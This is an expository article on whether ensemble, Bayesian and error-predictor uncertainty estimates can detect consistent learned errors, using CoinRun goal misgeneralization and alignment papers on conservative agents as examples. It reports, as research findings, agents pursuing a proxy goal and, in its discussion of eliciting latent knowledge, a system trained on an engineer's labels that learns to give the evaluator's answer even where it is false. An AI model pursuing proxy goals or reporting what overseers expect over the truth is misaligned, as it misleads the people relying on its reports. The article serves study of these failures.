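# Can Uncertainty Estimates Tell a Consistently Wrong Rule from Random Errors?

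## Consistent errors, random errors and the uncertainty of a model

Uncertainty estimation tries to measure how far a model's prediction can be trusted. Most methods train several models, consider many possible versions of one model, or run a single model many times, and treat variation in the answers as a sign of uncertainty. Researchers then divide this variation into a part due to noise in the data and a part due to gaps in what the model has learned, hoping to detect the gaps before the model fails on unfamiliar inputs. Whether this works depends on how the model fails. Some errors change from one run to the next, but others come from a rule that the model learned in training and applies every time, which may produce no variation.

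The video game CoinRun provides a clear example of a wrong rule. It is one of the arcade-style games in the Procgen suite, whose levels are generated by a program so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent by trial and error towards behaviour that earns more reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agent reached it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent got past the obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

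An imaginary second agent has learned the intended goal but plays less well than the wall-runner. It heads for the coin wherever the coin lies, but sometimes mistimes a jump and falls. Both agents miss coins, and over a batch of levels they might even miss equally many. If each agent retries a level it has just failed, the clumsy one will often succeed, while the wall-runner will miss the coin again for the same reason. The clumsy agent's error is a random slip, which appears on some runs and not on others with the same input, so extra attempts help. The wall-runner has a wrong rule, or systematic error, which is a learned regularity that gives the same wrong output whenever a certain kind of input appears, so extra attempts don't help.

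### Goal misgeneralization and distribution shift

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They count it separately from capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the path came from something pursuing a goal, and its probability is averaged over the goals the agent might have had. In the second, the path came from a "device", a fixed table of reactions with no goal behind it, and its probability is averaged over possible tables. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and the observed paths are more probable, on average, under the goal-based explanation than under the device-based one. In a gridworld small enough to compute both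 averages, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while a policy that failed by wandering scored 0.07. But a policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999, so the score doesn't distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from pursuing the right one. The definition distinguishes them by the low reward, which someone has to measure against the intended goal.

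*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) broadens the definition from reinforcement learning to any learning system. It requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but that its behaviour fit some other goal. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if a little further tuning would enable it to do the task. The definition concerns only behaviour and does not assume that the model represents a goal internally or desires to reach it. In one case, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was given ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each example the model asked for their values first. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked what 6 was before answering.

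Shah and colleagues don't count cases where a model "breaks" or acts randomly as goal misgeneralization. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a failure of capability, but an agent that gets stuck in the same place on every attempt is making a consistent error. The distinction between goals and capabilities therefore differs from the one between wrong rules and random errors, and goal misgeneralization is only one of several kinds of wrong rule.

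Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use, triggers the errors in all these cases. Before the shift, a wrong rule can go unnoticed. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a model's parameters that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Training scores don't distinguish the two, so which one emerges depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" and "go right" produce the same moves on every training level. Holding some of those levels back for a test would not reveal the difference, because the coin is at the right end there too.

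*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a proxy (a substitute goal that usually coincides with the true one) and those that do not. A "proxy-distinguishing" shift raises the share of distinguishing levels from α in training to a larger β in deployment. Misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to zero and most concerning when β is close to one. In the original CoinRun training set, α is zero.

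An agent can also cause a shift through its own actions. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, so the agent did better by preferring shields to apples. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a situation it had rarely met in training, but it kept collecting shields.

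Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, because it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. This matters for uncertainty estimation because if one network learns a proxy for these reasons, another network with the same design and data probably will too.

### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, so more data would not remove it, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned and could be removed with more knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions whose possible answers are "head" and "tail". Nobody can do better than even odds when predicting the toss of a fair coin. A person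 who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they could find the answer in a dictionary.

The noise may come from a sensor or from people who disagree about labels, and the ignorance may come from having too little data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a training set with a hundred dogs and one cat. The resulting model does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would fix this. Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on the set-up, however. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when each case has a single feature, so some of the uncertainty looks irreducible. Adding a second feature separates the classes cleanly, which shows that the apparent noise came from a missing measurement.

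By these definitions, the wall-runner's error is epistemic, because nothing about a level with a moved coin is random and training on such levels would supply the missing knowledge. But an *estimate* of epistemic uncertainty will not necessarily be high on those levels. Valdenegro-Toro states the usual expectation that model uncertainty will be higher for inputs that fall in gaps in the training set, and suggests that a confidence score can even serve as a simple explanation of an error, namely that the model was wrong because it was uncertain and lacked the required knowledge. The wall-runner, however, may be entirely certain even though it lacks that knowledge. The same lecture notes include an example where the expectation fails, in which a network trained on handwritten digits has low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing.

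Hüllermeier and Waegeman are more cautious about shifts. One can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses and attach a confidence interval to the estimate. If somebody might swap the coin between tosses, the interval loses its meaning, and assessing the uncertainty becomes "difficult, if not impossible".

### Three ways to produce a spread

A single ordinary network gives probabilities, say 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for another, but these don't show how much they would change if training had gone differently. To measure this, a method has to vary something and record the spread, meaning how much the predictions differ from one version to the next. The three main families of methods vary different things.

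An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five networks by default. All five have the same design and learn from the whole training set. They differ in their random starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and in the order in which they see the examples, both of which depend on the training seed. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. An older alternative, the bootstrap, also varies the data by training each member on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the training set and containing about 63% of its distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their networks perform worse and left it out.

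Bayesian neural networks vary the weights themselves. Ideally, they would use the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate model given the data. The exact posterior is out of reach for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) replaced each fixed weight with a bell curve whose centre and width are learned in training. To make a prediction, the method draws a full set of weights from these curves, runs the network, repeats with fresh draws and averages the results. This needs only twice the parameters of an ordinary network and gives, in effect, an unlimited ensemble, though all its members come from a single learned distribution. Monte Carlo dropout, the method of *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), needs fewer parameters still. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the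 network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If dropout is left on after training, repeated runs on the same input give different answers, and their variation serves as an estimate of uncertainty about the weights.

Repeated sampling does not change the model. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and the software draws from them, so the same question can produce different answers. Many game-playing agents draw their moves in a similar way. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used repeated runs to measure what an agent prefers. They trained agents to seek an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then ran each trained agent for 100 episodes with every possible pair of objects and recorded how often it reached each object first. An agent that picks the red cross 98 times in 100 has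 a stable preference. The mazes vary as well as the draws, so the variation in those counts does not come only from random errors on one fixed input.

It is easy to lose track of what each method holds constant.

| Method | What varies between answers | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Training seed: starting weights and order of examples | Training data, network design |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Training data, by resampling, and usually the seed | The pool of examples, network design |
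| Bayesian network or Monte Carlo dropout | Weights, drawn from an approximate posterior | Training data, network design |
| Repeated sampling | The draw of the output | Training data, network design, weights |

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, stress that these sources do not substitute for one another. A deep ensemble, for instance, does not measure how the predictions would have changed with a different training set. The bootstrap partly does, but it can only resample the existing examples. In CoinRun, every resample of the training levels still has the coin at the right end. None of the methods in the table varies the coin's position, which is the change that would expose the wrong rule.

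### Splitting the total

A short calculation can split the combined uncertainty of several predictions into two parts. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives one version that uses entropy and another that uses variance.

Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p(y) over the possible answers y it is

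H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in units of bits. With two answers it runs from 0, when one answer has probability 1, to 1 bit, when the odds are even. Suppose an ensemble has M members, member i gives the probabilities pᵢ, and p̄ is their average. The entropy of p̄ is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the part that remains once a particular member has been singled out, and the standard reading treats it as aleatoric. The difference is the disagreement, which the standard reading treats as epistemic:

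H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + disagreement.

The disagreement is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. It is also a mutual information, which measures how much we would expect to learn about which member to believe if we saw the true answer. The same formula applies to Bayesian networks, with sampled sets of weights in place of members.

The variance version suits numerical predictions. If w stands for the member or the draw of weights, then

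Var(y) = average over w of Var(y | w) + variance over w of E(y | w).

The first term is the noise that each model predicts, and the second is the spread of the models' average predictions around their common mean. As before, the first is usually called aleatoric and the second epistemic.

Repeated sampling of one fixed model gives only part of this. With a single set of weights, the samples estimate that model's own entropy, and the disagreement term is zero by construction. Langosco and colleagues trained their game-playing agent with a small bonus for keeping its choice of moves random, a common way to encourage exploration, so some of its entropy may reflect that bonus rather than doubt about where to go.

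Depeweg and colleagues wanted the split for two practical purposes. One was active learning, which means choosing which new examples to label. Their rule picks the inputs with the largest epistemic term, since the model should learn most from those labels. This works as intended when the members disagree about what the model hasn't learned, but if they agree on a wrong answer, the rule gives the lowest rank to the example that would correct them.

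### Five members and two answers

In an invented example, five networks receive a CoinRun level with the coin somewhere in the middle, and each assigns probabilities to two destinations, "coin" and "wall". The right answer is "coin". A real agent chooses individual moves, not destinations, but the arithmetic works the same way.

| Case | What the five members give | Average probability of "coin" | Total (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
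|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | All give 0.7 to "coin" | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| (b) | Three give 0.99 to "wall", two give 0.99 to "coin" | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| (c) | All give 0.99 to "wall" | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| (d) | All give 0.99 to "coin" | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In case (a) the members are unsure in the same way. If the system samples its answer from these probabilities, it will go to the wall about three times in ten, and these errors will be random. If it always takes the more probable answer, it will make no mistake here. The uncertainty figures are identical either way. All 0.88 bits also count as aleatoric, although the level contains no randomness and more training might well remove the uncertainty.

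The methods are best suited to case (b). Each member is nearly certain, so the average entropy is small, but the members are certain of different things, so the disagreement is large. A majority vote would send the agent to the wall. Somebody watching the disagreement would at least know not to rely on the vote, though not which group of members is right.

Cases (c) and (d) have the same numbers in every uncertainty column, although the system is wrong 99 times in 100 in (c) and right 99 times in 100 in (d). Variance doesn't distinguish them either. With "coin" counted as 1 and "wall" as 0, both have a variance of 0.0099 within members and none between them. By comparison, the total variance is 0.21 in (a), all of it within members, and 0.24 in (b), of which 0.23 is between members. More samples would not help, because a hundred draws from one member would give about 99 walls and one coin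 in (c), and about 99 coins and one wall in (d). These draws are equally scattered, even though the rare answer is correct in (c) and wrong in (d).

The formulas give the same result for (c) and (d) because swapping the names of the two answers turns one case into the other, and the calculation uses neither the names nor the right answer. The cases differ in bias, the gap between the average prediction and the right answer. The spread does not include bias, as Jiménez and colleagues argue in more general terms.

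Case (c) matters little in practice if separately trained models rarely learn the same wrong rule. There is some reason to think this is not rare, since Langosco and colleagues found that the misdirected behaviour in CoinRun was consistent across training seeds, and a deep ensemble varies only the seed. But if just one of the five members in (c) had learned to go for the coin and gave it a probability of 0.99, the disagreement would rise from 0 to 0.65 bits, which is enough to serve as a warning. One wall-runner among the members of (d) would produce the same figure. The value of low disagreement as evidence that an ensemble is right therefore depends on how often models with the same data and design share an error.

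## What theory says the spread of predictions can and cannot show

Statisticians commonly split the expected error of a prediction into noise, bias and variance. This split explains how five networks can agree completely and all be wrong, and it shows what extra information would reveal the mistake.

### Noise, bias and variance

Take one fixed input and a number y to predict. Let f be the average value of y for that input, and σ² the variance of the noise around f. Training produces a prediction ŷ, which would have come out differently with another seed or another sample of data. Let m be the average of ŷ over all such training runs. The error is then the sum of three gaps:

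y − ŷ = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − ŷ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products, and the cross products vanish on average. Two of them contain the noise y − f, which averages zero and does not depend on how training went. The last one multiplies f − m, a fixed number, by m − ŷ, which averages zero by the definition of m. This leaves

E(y − ŷ)² = σ² + (f − m)² + E(ŷ − m)²,

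or noise plus squared bias plus variance.

An ensemble's members are a sample of the possible training runs, so their mean prediction estimates m, and their scatter around that mean estimates the variance, the last term. Both estimates use only the predictions. The bias also depends on f, the right answer, which cannot be determined from any set of predictions. Adding 3 to every member's prediction would shift the bias by 3 but leave the spread unchanged.

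Labelled examples give indirect access to the bias. The average squared error on them estimates the sum of noise, variance and squared bias, so subtracting the variance leaves noise plus squared bias. Separating those two requires either knowing the noise already or having several labels for the same input. In *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024) study models that combine known equations with a neural network, and they point out that researchers often assume the bias is zero. They make the same assumption but say they cannot guarantee it. A neural network can in principle approximate almost any function, but with small or medium amounts of data some bias typically remains.

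Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what the average m covers. Suppose one seed in five produces an agent that runs to the wall in CoinRun. This agent adds to the variance across seeds, so an ensemble can detect the mistake. But if someone has only that network and samples its moves repeatedly, m is the network's own average behaviour, and the same mistake is entirely bias. A wrong rule that every seed learns is bias in both calculations. A random slip counts as variance if the average includes repeated draws of the output.

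Squared error suits numerical predictions. For probabilities, researchers use strictly proper scoring rules, penalties that are lowest on average only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One is the log score, −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) extends the split into noise, bias and variance to all such rules under mild technical conditions. The noise becomes the entropy of the true probabilities. The bias is the extra penalty for using the models' central prediction in place of the true probabilities, and the variance is the average gap between the central prediction and the individual ones.

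The central prediction depends on the score. For the log score, it is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting variance differs from the disagreement in bits given by the entropy calculation, which uses the ordinary average. The table applies both scores to the earlier example of five networks, in which the right answer is "coin" and there is no noise.

| What the five members give | Squared bias (squared error) | Variance (squared error) | Bias in bits (log score) | Variance in bits (log score) |
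|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.7 to "coin" | 0.09 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Three give 0.99 to "wall", two give 0.99 to "coin" | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 2.18 |
| All give 0.99 to "wall" | 0.98 | 0 | 6.64 | 0 |
| All give 0.99 to "coin" | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Whenever the members agree, the variance is zero, whether the squared bias is 0.0001 or 0.98.

### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues use this split to argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. They distinguish five sources:

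- Approximation error: even the best model that the chosen design allows differs from the truth.
- Estimation bias: the average trained model differs from that best model, because data are limited and because training includes regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely.
- Data uncertainty: a different sample of training data would have produced a different model.
- Procedural uncertainty: a different seed would have produced a different model.
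- Distributional uncertainty: the inputs in use differ from those in training.

Approximation error and estimation bias make up the bias term, while data and procedural uncertainty make up the variance. Jiménez and colleagues think that estimation bias deserves more attention than it gets, since large networks have little approximation error because they can represent almost any function. CoinRun seems to fit this view. A network that can steer past enemies could presumably also represent "go to the coin", yet the trained agents all tend to make the same error once the coin moves.

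Regularization makes the omission of bias worse. A regularized model responds less to the quirks of its training data, so variance falls while bias rises. An ensemble's predictions may then agree more closely without being any more accurate.

Bias can also end up in the aleatoric estimate. Many networks for numerical prediction have two outputs, a prediction f̂ and a noise variance s, and learn both by minimizing the average of

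(y − f̂)² / (2s) + (log s) / 2.

The first term penalizes a small s when the errors are large, and the second penalizes a large s. For a given f̂, the sum is smallest when s equals the average squared error, which is σ² + (f − f̂)². Suppose that the true mean is 10, the noise variance is 1 and regularization holds the prediction at 7. The network will learn a noise variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the error in its prediction. Someone who reads this figure as aleatoric will conclude that it cannot be reduced, although a better model would remove most of it. Some researchers propose fitting the prediction first and the noise afterwards. This may improve f̂, but s will still include any error that remains.

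However, this leak requires labelled errors. The wall-runner made few errors in training, so nothing there would have raised a noise estimate, and it has no labels from levels where the coin was moved. Bias on the training data can therefore be counted as noise, while bias on unfamiliar inputs may not appear in the estimates at all.

Even the variance estimate is partial. If D is the training set, the total variance of the prediction is

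Var(ŷ) = average over D of Var(ŷ | D) + variance over D of E(ŷ | D),

where the variance and the mean for a given D run over seeds. Suppose that two training sets were equally likely. With one of them, the seeds scatter around a prediction of 4 with a variance of 1, and with the other they scatter around 8, also with a variance of 1. The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5. A deep ensemble trains all its members on the one set that exists, so its spread comes to 1, and adding members only measures that 1 more precisely.

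Measuring the whole variance requires many independent training sets and several seeds for each, which Jiménez and colleagues use in simulations. In CoinRun, even this would not reveal the problem, because new training levels have the coin in the same place as resampled ones.

They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. For the wall-runner, the held-out data must include levels where the coin has been moved.

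Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, replies that a spread can still deserve trust under a condition that people can test. The test groups together all inputs that receive the same set of member predictions. Hoarau calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if, in every such group, the mean prediction equals P, the share of inputs for which the answer is yes. If φ stands for the individual members' predictions, the algebra used above gives

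average of (P − φ)² = (P − mean of φ)² + variance of φ.

The model is therefore calibrated exactly when its spread equals the members' average squared distance from the true frequency. Hoarau also proves that a calibrated model's spread adds no information about the answer beyond the mean.

Hoarau regards this result as complementary to the earlier argument because Jiménez and colleagues compare predictions with the truth about each input, while Hoarau compares them with a frequency over inputs that the model treats alike. This difference is large for wrong rules. Suppose five networks give 0.99 to "wall" on every level, and the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a hundred. "Wall" is then right 99% of the time, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated in Hoarau's sense, but it is wrong on every level with a moved coin. If the share of such levels rises to a half, the ensemble is no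 longer calibrated, but detecting this requires labels from the new levels.

### Keeping both rules alive

A defender of Bayesian methods could answer that an ideal learner would keep every rule that fits the data, weighting each by its posterior probability, instead of settling on one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases a safety proposal on this idea. Its "Scientist AI" would hold a posterior over theories of the world, favouring simpler theories among those consistent with the data, to avoid predictions that are both wrong and overconfident.

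Suppose a learner considers only two rules, "go right" with a prior probability of 0.9 and "reach the coin" with 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the observed data. Both rules predict the same moves on a training level, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, even after a million more training levels.

On a level with a moved coin, "go right" predicts "wall" and "reach the coin" predicts "coin". If each rule is certain of its answer, all the entropy of the averaged prediction is disagreement:

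−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The disagreement is 0 on the training levels, so the ideal learner gives a warning where an ensemble of five wall-runners gives none. The warning would be the same size if "reach the coin" had the 0.9 instead, so it doesn't show which rule is wrong.

The size of the disagreement depends on the prior. If "go right" starts at 0.999, the disagreement falls to 0.01 bits, which a monitoring system could easily overlook. Such a lopsided prior is plausible. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives an example of a prior that halves a rule's weight for every extra bit in the program that computes it. If "reach the coin" needs ten more bits than "go right", the odds against it are 1,024 to 1, which gives "go right" a probability of about 0.999 and "reach the coin" about 0.001. A preference for simple rules usually keeps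 a learner from overfitting, but here it favors "go right" over the intended goal.

Practical systems can also take only a limited number of draws from the posterior. If the posterior gives "go right" a probability of 0.9, five independent draws will all be "go right" with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the measured disagreement will then be zero. A 95% chance of drawing "reach the coin" at least once takes 29 draws, or about 3,000 if "go right" has probability 0.999. Real approximations of the posterior may do worse. Jiménez and colleagues note that methods that fit a simple distribution to the posterior often capture only one cluster of good solutions. If every model in that cluster goes right, more draws will still show no disagreement.

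A single informative label achieves much more. Suppose that somebody labels one moved-coin level with the answer "coin". To allow for slips, let "reach the coin" give this label a probability of 0.99 and "go right" a probability of 0.01. The posterior probability of "go right" becomes

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083,

or about 8%. If "go right" starts at 0.999, the first label brings it down only to 91%, but a second brings it to 9%.

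All of this requires "reach the coin" to be one of the candidates. If the truth is missing from the set, the posterior concentrates on the best candidate available, and its intervals may be too narrow or too wide (reviewed in *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021). Hoarau's experiment with Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between two classes, illustrates the problem. The method's uncertainty was almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data for which a straight boundary was right, but it was among the worst of the Bayesian and ensemble methods on a standard set of small photographs.

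### Training that fits two goals equally well

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the two-rule problem as "goal-environment ambiguity". A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both goals on every distribution of situations in training. The original CoinRun levels fit this description.

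Their lemma assumes that the training method may return any agent that acts optimally in training, and that the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that leads to very poor results elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the method may return an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses an agent that pursues the other goal optimally everywhere. Its behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended goal, so the method may return it. In the new situations, it remains competent but does very badly by the intended goal.

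The lemma shows only that this bad outcome *may* happen and does not give its probability. Real training methods favour some optimal agents over others, much as the prior favours one rule in the Bayesian example. The lemma also concerns only one trained agent, so it does not establish whether several training runs would produce the same goal. If they produced different goals, an ensemble could detect the ambiguity.

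The paper then applies the lemma to the problem in its title, which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. One of its examples is a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the training data equally well. The two rules give different answers only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

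Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every optimal agent gives the evaluator's answer, even where that answer is false. An ensemble of such agents would agree on the evaluator's mistakes, so the spread of its predictions would not reveal them. If the mistakes are unpredictable noise, honest answers may still earn the most reward.

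### Acting on an unlikely candidate

A rule with a posterior probability of 0.001 has almost no effect on an average over the posterior. A system can instead give such a rule more influence when it chooses what to do, and under strong assumptions this leads to a guarantee. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent that can ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose an action for it. The agent keeps one posterior over models of the world, which include the rewards, and another over models of the mentor.

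At each step the agent collects the most probable world-models until they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among these models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model from the posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn under them. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

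In a simplified version of the coin example, the two world-models are "the reward is at the wall" and "the reward is at the coin". If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and β is 0.95, the agent must consider both. When it can visit only one of the two places, its worst-case reward is zero either way, so it asks. If the weights are 0.999 and 0.001, the wall model's weight alone exceeds β, and the agent has no reason for caution. It would consider the coin model again only if β were at least 0.999.

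Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the agent's probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove an upper bound on the chance that the agent will be the first to cause a given event, such as a catastrophe its designers never thought to describe. The event can be almost anything that a program could recognize within set limits of time and memory.

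The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world in which all reward stops once the event has happened. Until then, the copy and the true world predict exactly the same observations, so data can never reduce the copy's weight relative to the true world's. This kind of tie hid the wrong rule in CoinRun, but here it protects the agent. As long as β is high enough to include the copy, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks. If the copy's prior weight is w, the probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. With w = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, this is 99%.

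The guarantee holds only if the candidates include the true world and the mentor's actual policy. Cohen and Hutter point out that the assumption about the world is harmless if the class is broad enough, such as all world-models that a computer could in principle approximate. But nobody can compute the posterior over such a class, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a model for practical approximations.

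The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues applies the same caution to copying a demonstrator. It considers every model of the demonstrator whose posterior weight clears a threshold. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. It then adds up these lowest probabilities, and asks the demonstrator with probability 1 minus the total. On an ordinary CoinRun level, "go right" and "reach the coin" assign identical probabilities, so the total is 1 and the learner never asks. On a level with a moved coin, "go right" assigns 0.99 to "wall" and "reach the coin" assigns 0.99 to "coin". The lowest probability is 0.01 for each answer, so the learner asks with probability 0.98. Lowering the weight of "reach the coin" from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't change this probability, provided that the weight still clears the threshold. In the earlier calculation, the same reduction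 in weight cut the disagreement from 0.47 to 0.01 bits.

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on a made-up travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations no longer suit them. The learner had about half a million candidate models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. However, the candidates included the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a main weakness of their results and consider it infeasible in many real settings, because a computer model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly.

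*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives upper limits on the probability of harm under the true but unknown hypothesis by searching for hypotheses that are both plausible and cautious. Estimating these limits again takes enough computing power to approximate the posterior.

### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by excess risk instead of spread, because spread misses systematic failures. Excess risk is a model's expected loss on an input minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve there. With squared error, this equals (f − f̂)², the squared difference between the model's prediction and the truth. It therefore includes errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

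Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, uses a second model to estimate excess risk. This model, called the error predictor, learns to predict the main model's loss on labelled examples that the main model has not trained on. Subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss gives the excess risk. The noise estimate can come from repeated measurements of the same input or from the known accuracy of an instrument. Where neither is available, Lahlou and colleagues skip the subtraction and accept a figure that is too high.

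They illustrate the difference with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that fits a curve with a band of uncertainty around it. The process had data at the two ends of an interval and none in the middle, where its band failed to contain the true curve. When refitted with five more points, the process was almost certain everywhere. An error predictor trained on the first process's actual errors gave more reasonable estimates of where that process was unreliable.

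An error predictor's training labels have to include inputs where the agent's rule fails. On held-out CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, the wall-runner makes few mistakes, so a predictor trained on those levels would learn to predict success. If some of the held-out levels have a moved coin, the predictor can learn that errors depend on the coin's position. But anyone who has such labels could also use them to train the agent.

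Lahlou and colleagues do both in settings where a system keeps choosing new examples to label. They first test the current model on each new example, which it has not seen, and then add the example to the training data for the next model. Retraining removes old errors, so error forecasts based on the input alone go out of date. They therefore also give the error predictor information about the current training set, such as how densely it covers the region around an input and how much the models' predictions vary there. When they removed this information, the estimates became unreliable.

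Density information could help on unlabeled inputs. If a model has usually failed on unfamiliar inputs, the error predictor can predict failure on another one. This works only if the new shift resembles earlier ones. Suppose the unfamiliar levels in the error predictor's training data had new backgrounds but still had the coin at the far right, and the wall-runner did well on them. The error predictor would then have learned that unfamiliar levels are safe, and would probably predict success when the coin moved.

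## Tests on data where the noise and the shift are known

With ordinary data, nobody knows how much of a model's error comes from noise and how much from a poor fit. Researchers therefore generate data from a formula, or distort photographs whose labels they already have, so that they can compare an uncertainty estimate with the noise or shift they introduced.

### A curve with known noise

Jiménez and colleagues tested their theoretical argument on data from the formula

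y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has variance x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve swings up and down about seven and a half times, with almost no noise. Beyond 0.4 it is smooth, but the standard deviation of the noise grows to 1. A correct split would show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of ten small networks on this data. On the left, all ten networks smoothed over some of the swings, so they were wrong in the same way. The ensemble's noise estimate there was far too high, and the networks disagreed little. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the data points lay on both sides of the smoothed curve, which made the poor fit look like noise. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 examples reduced the disagreement, but the noise estimate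 on the left stayed too high.

To measure how much the predictions vary, they drew 20 new training sets from the formula and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They used the variance across these 200 networks as a reference. The deep ensemble's estimate was well below this reference, but the two were much closer after they removed the variance due to the training data from the reference. This is expected, because the ensemble varies only the seed.

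They also tested seven other methods. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Average deviation from the true curve, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 |
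| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 |
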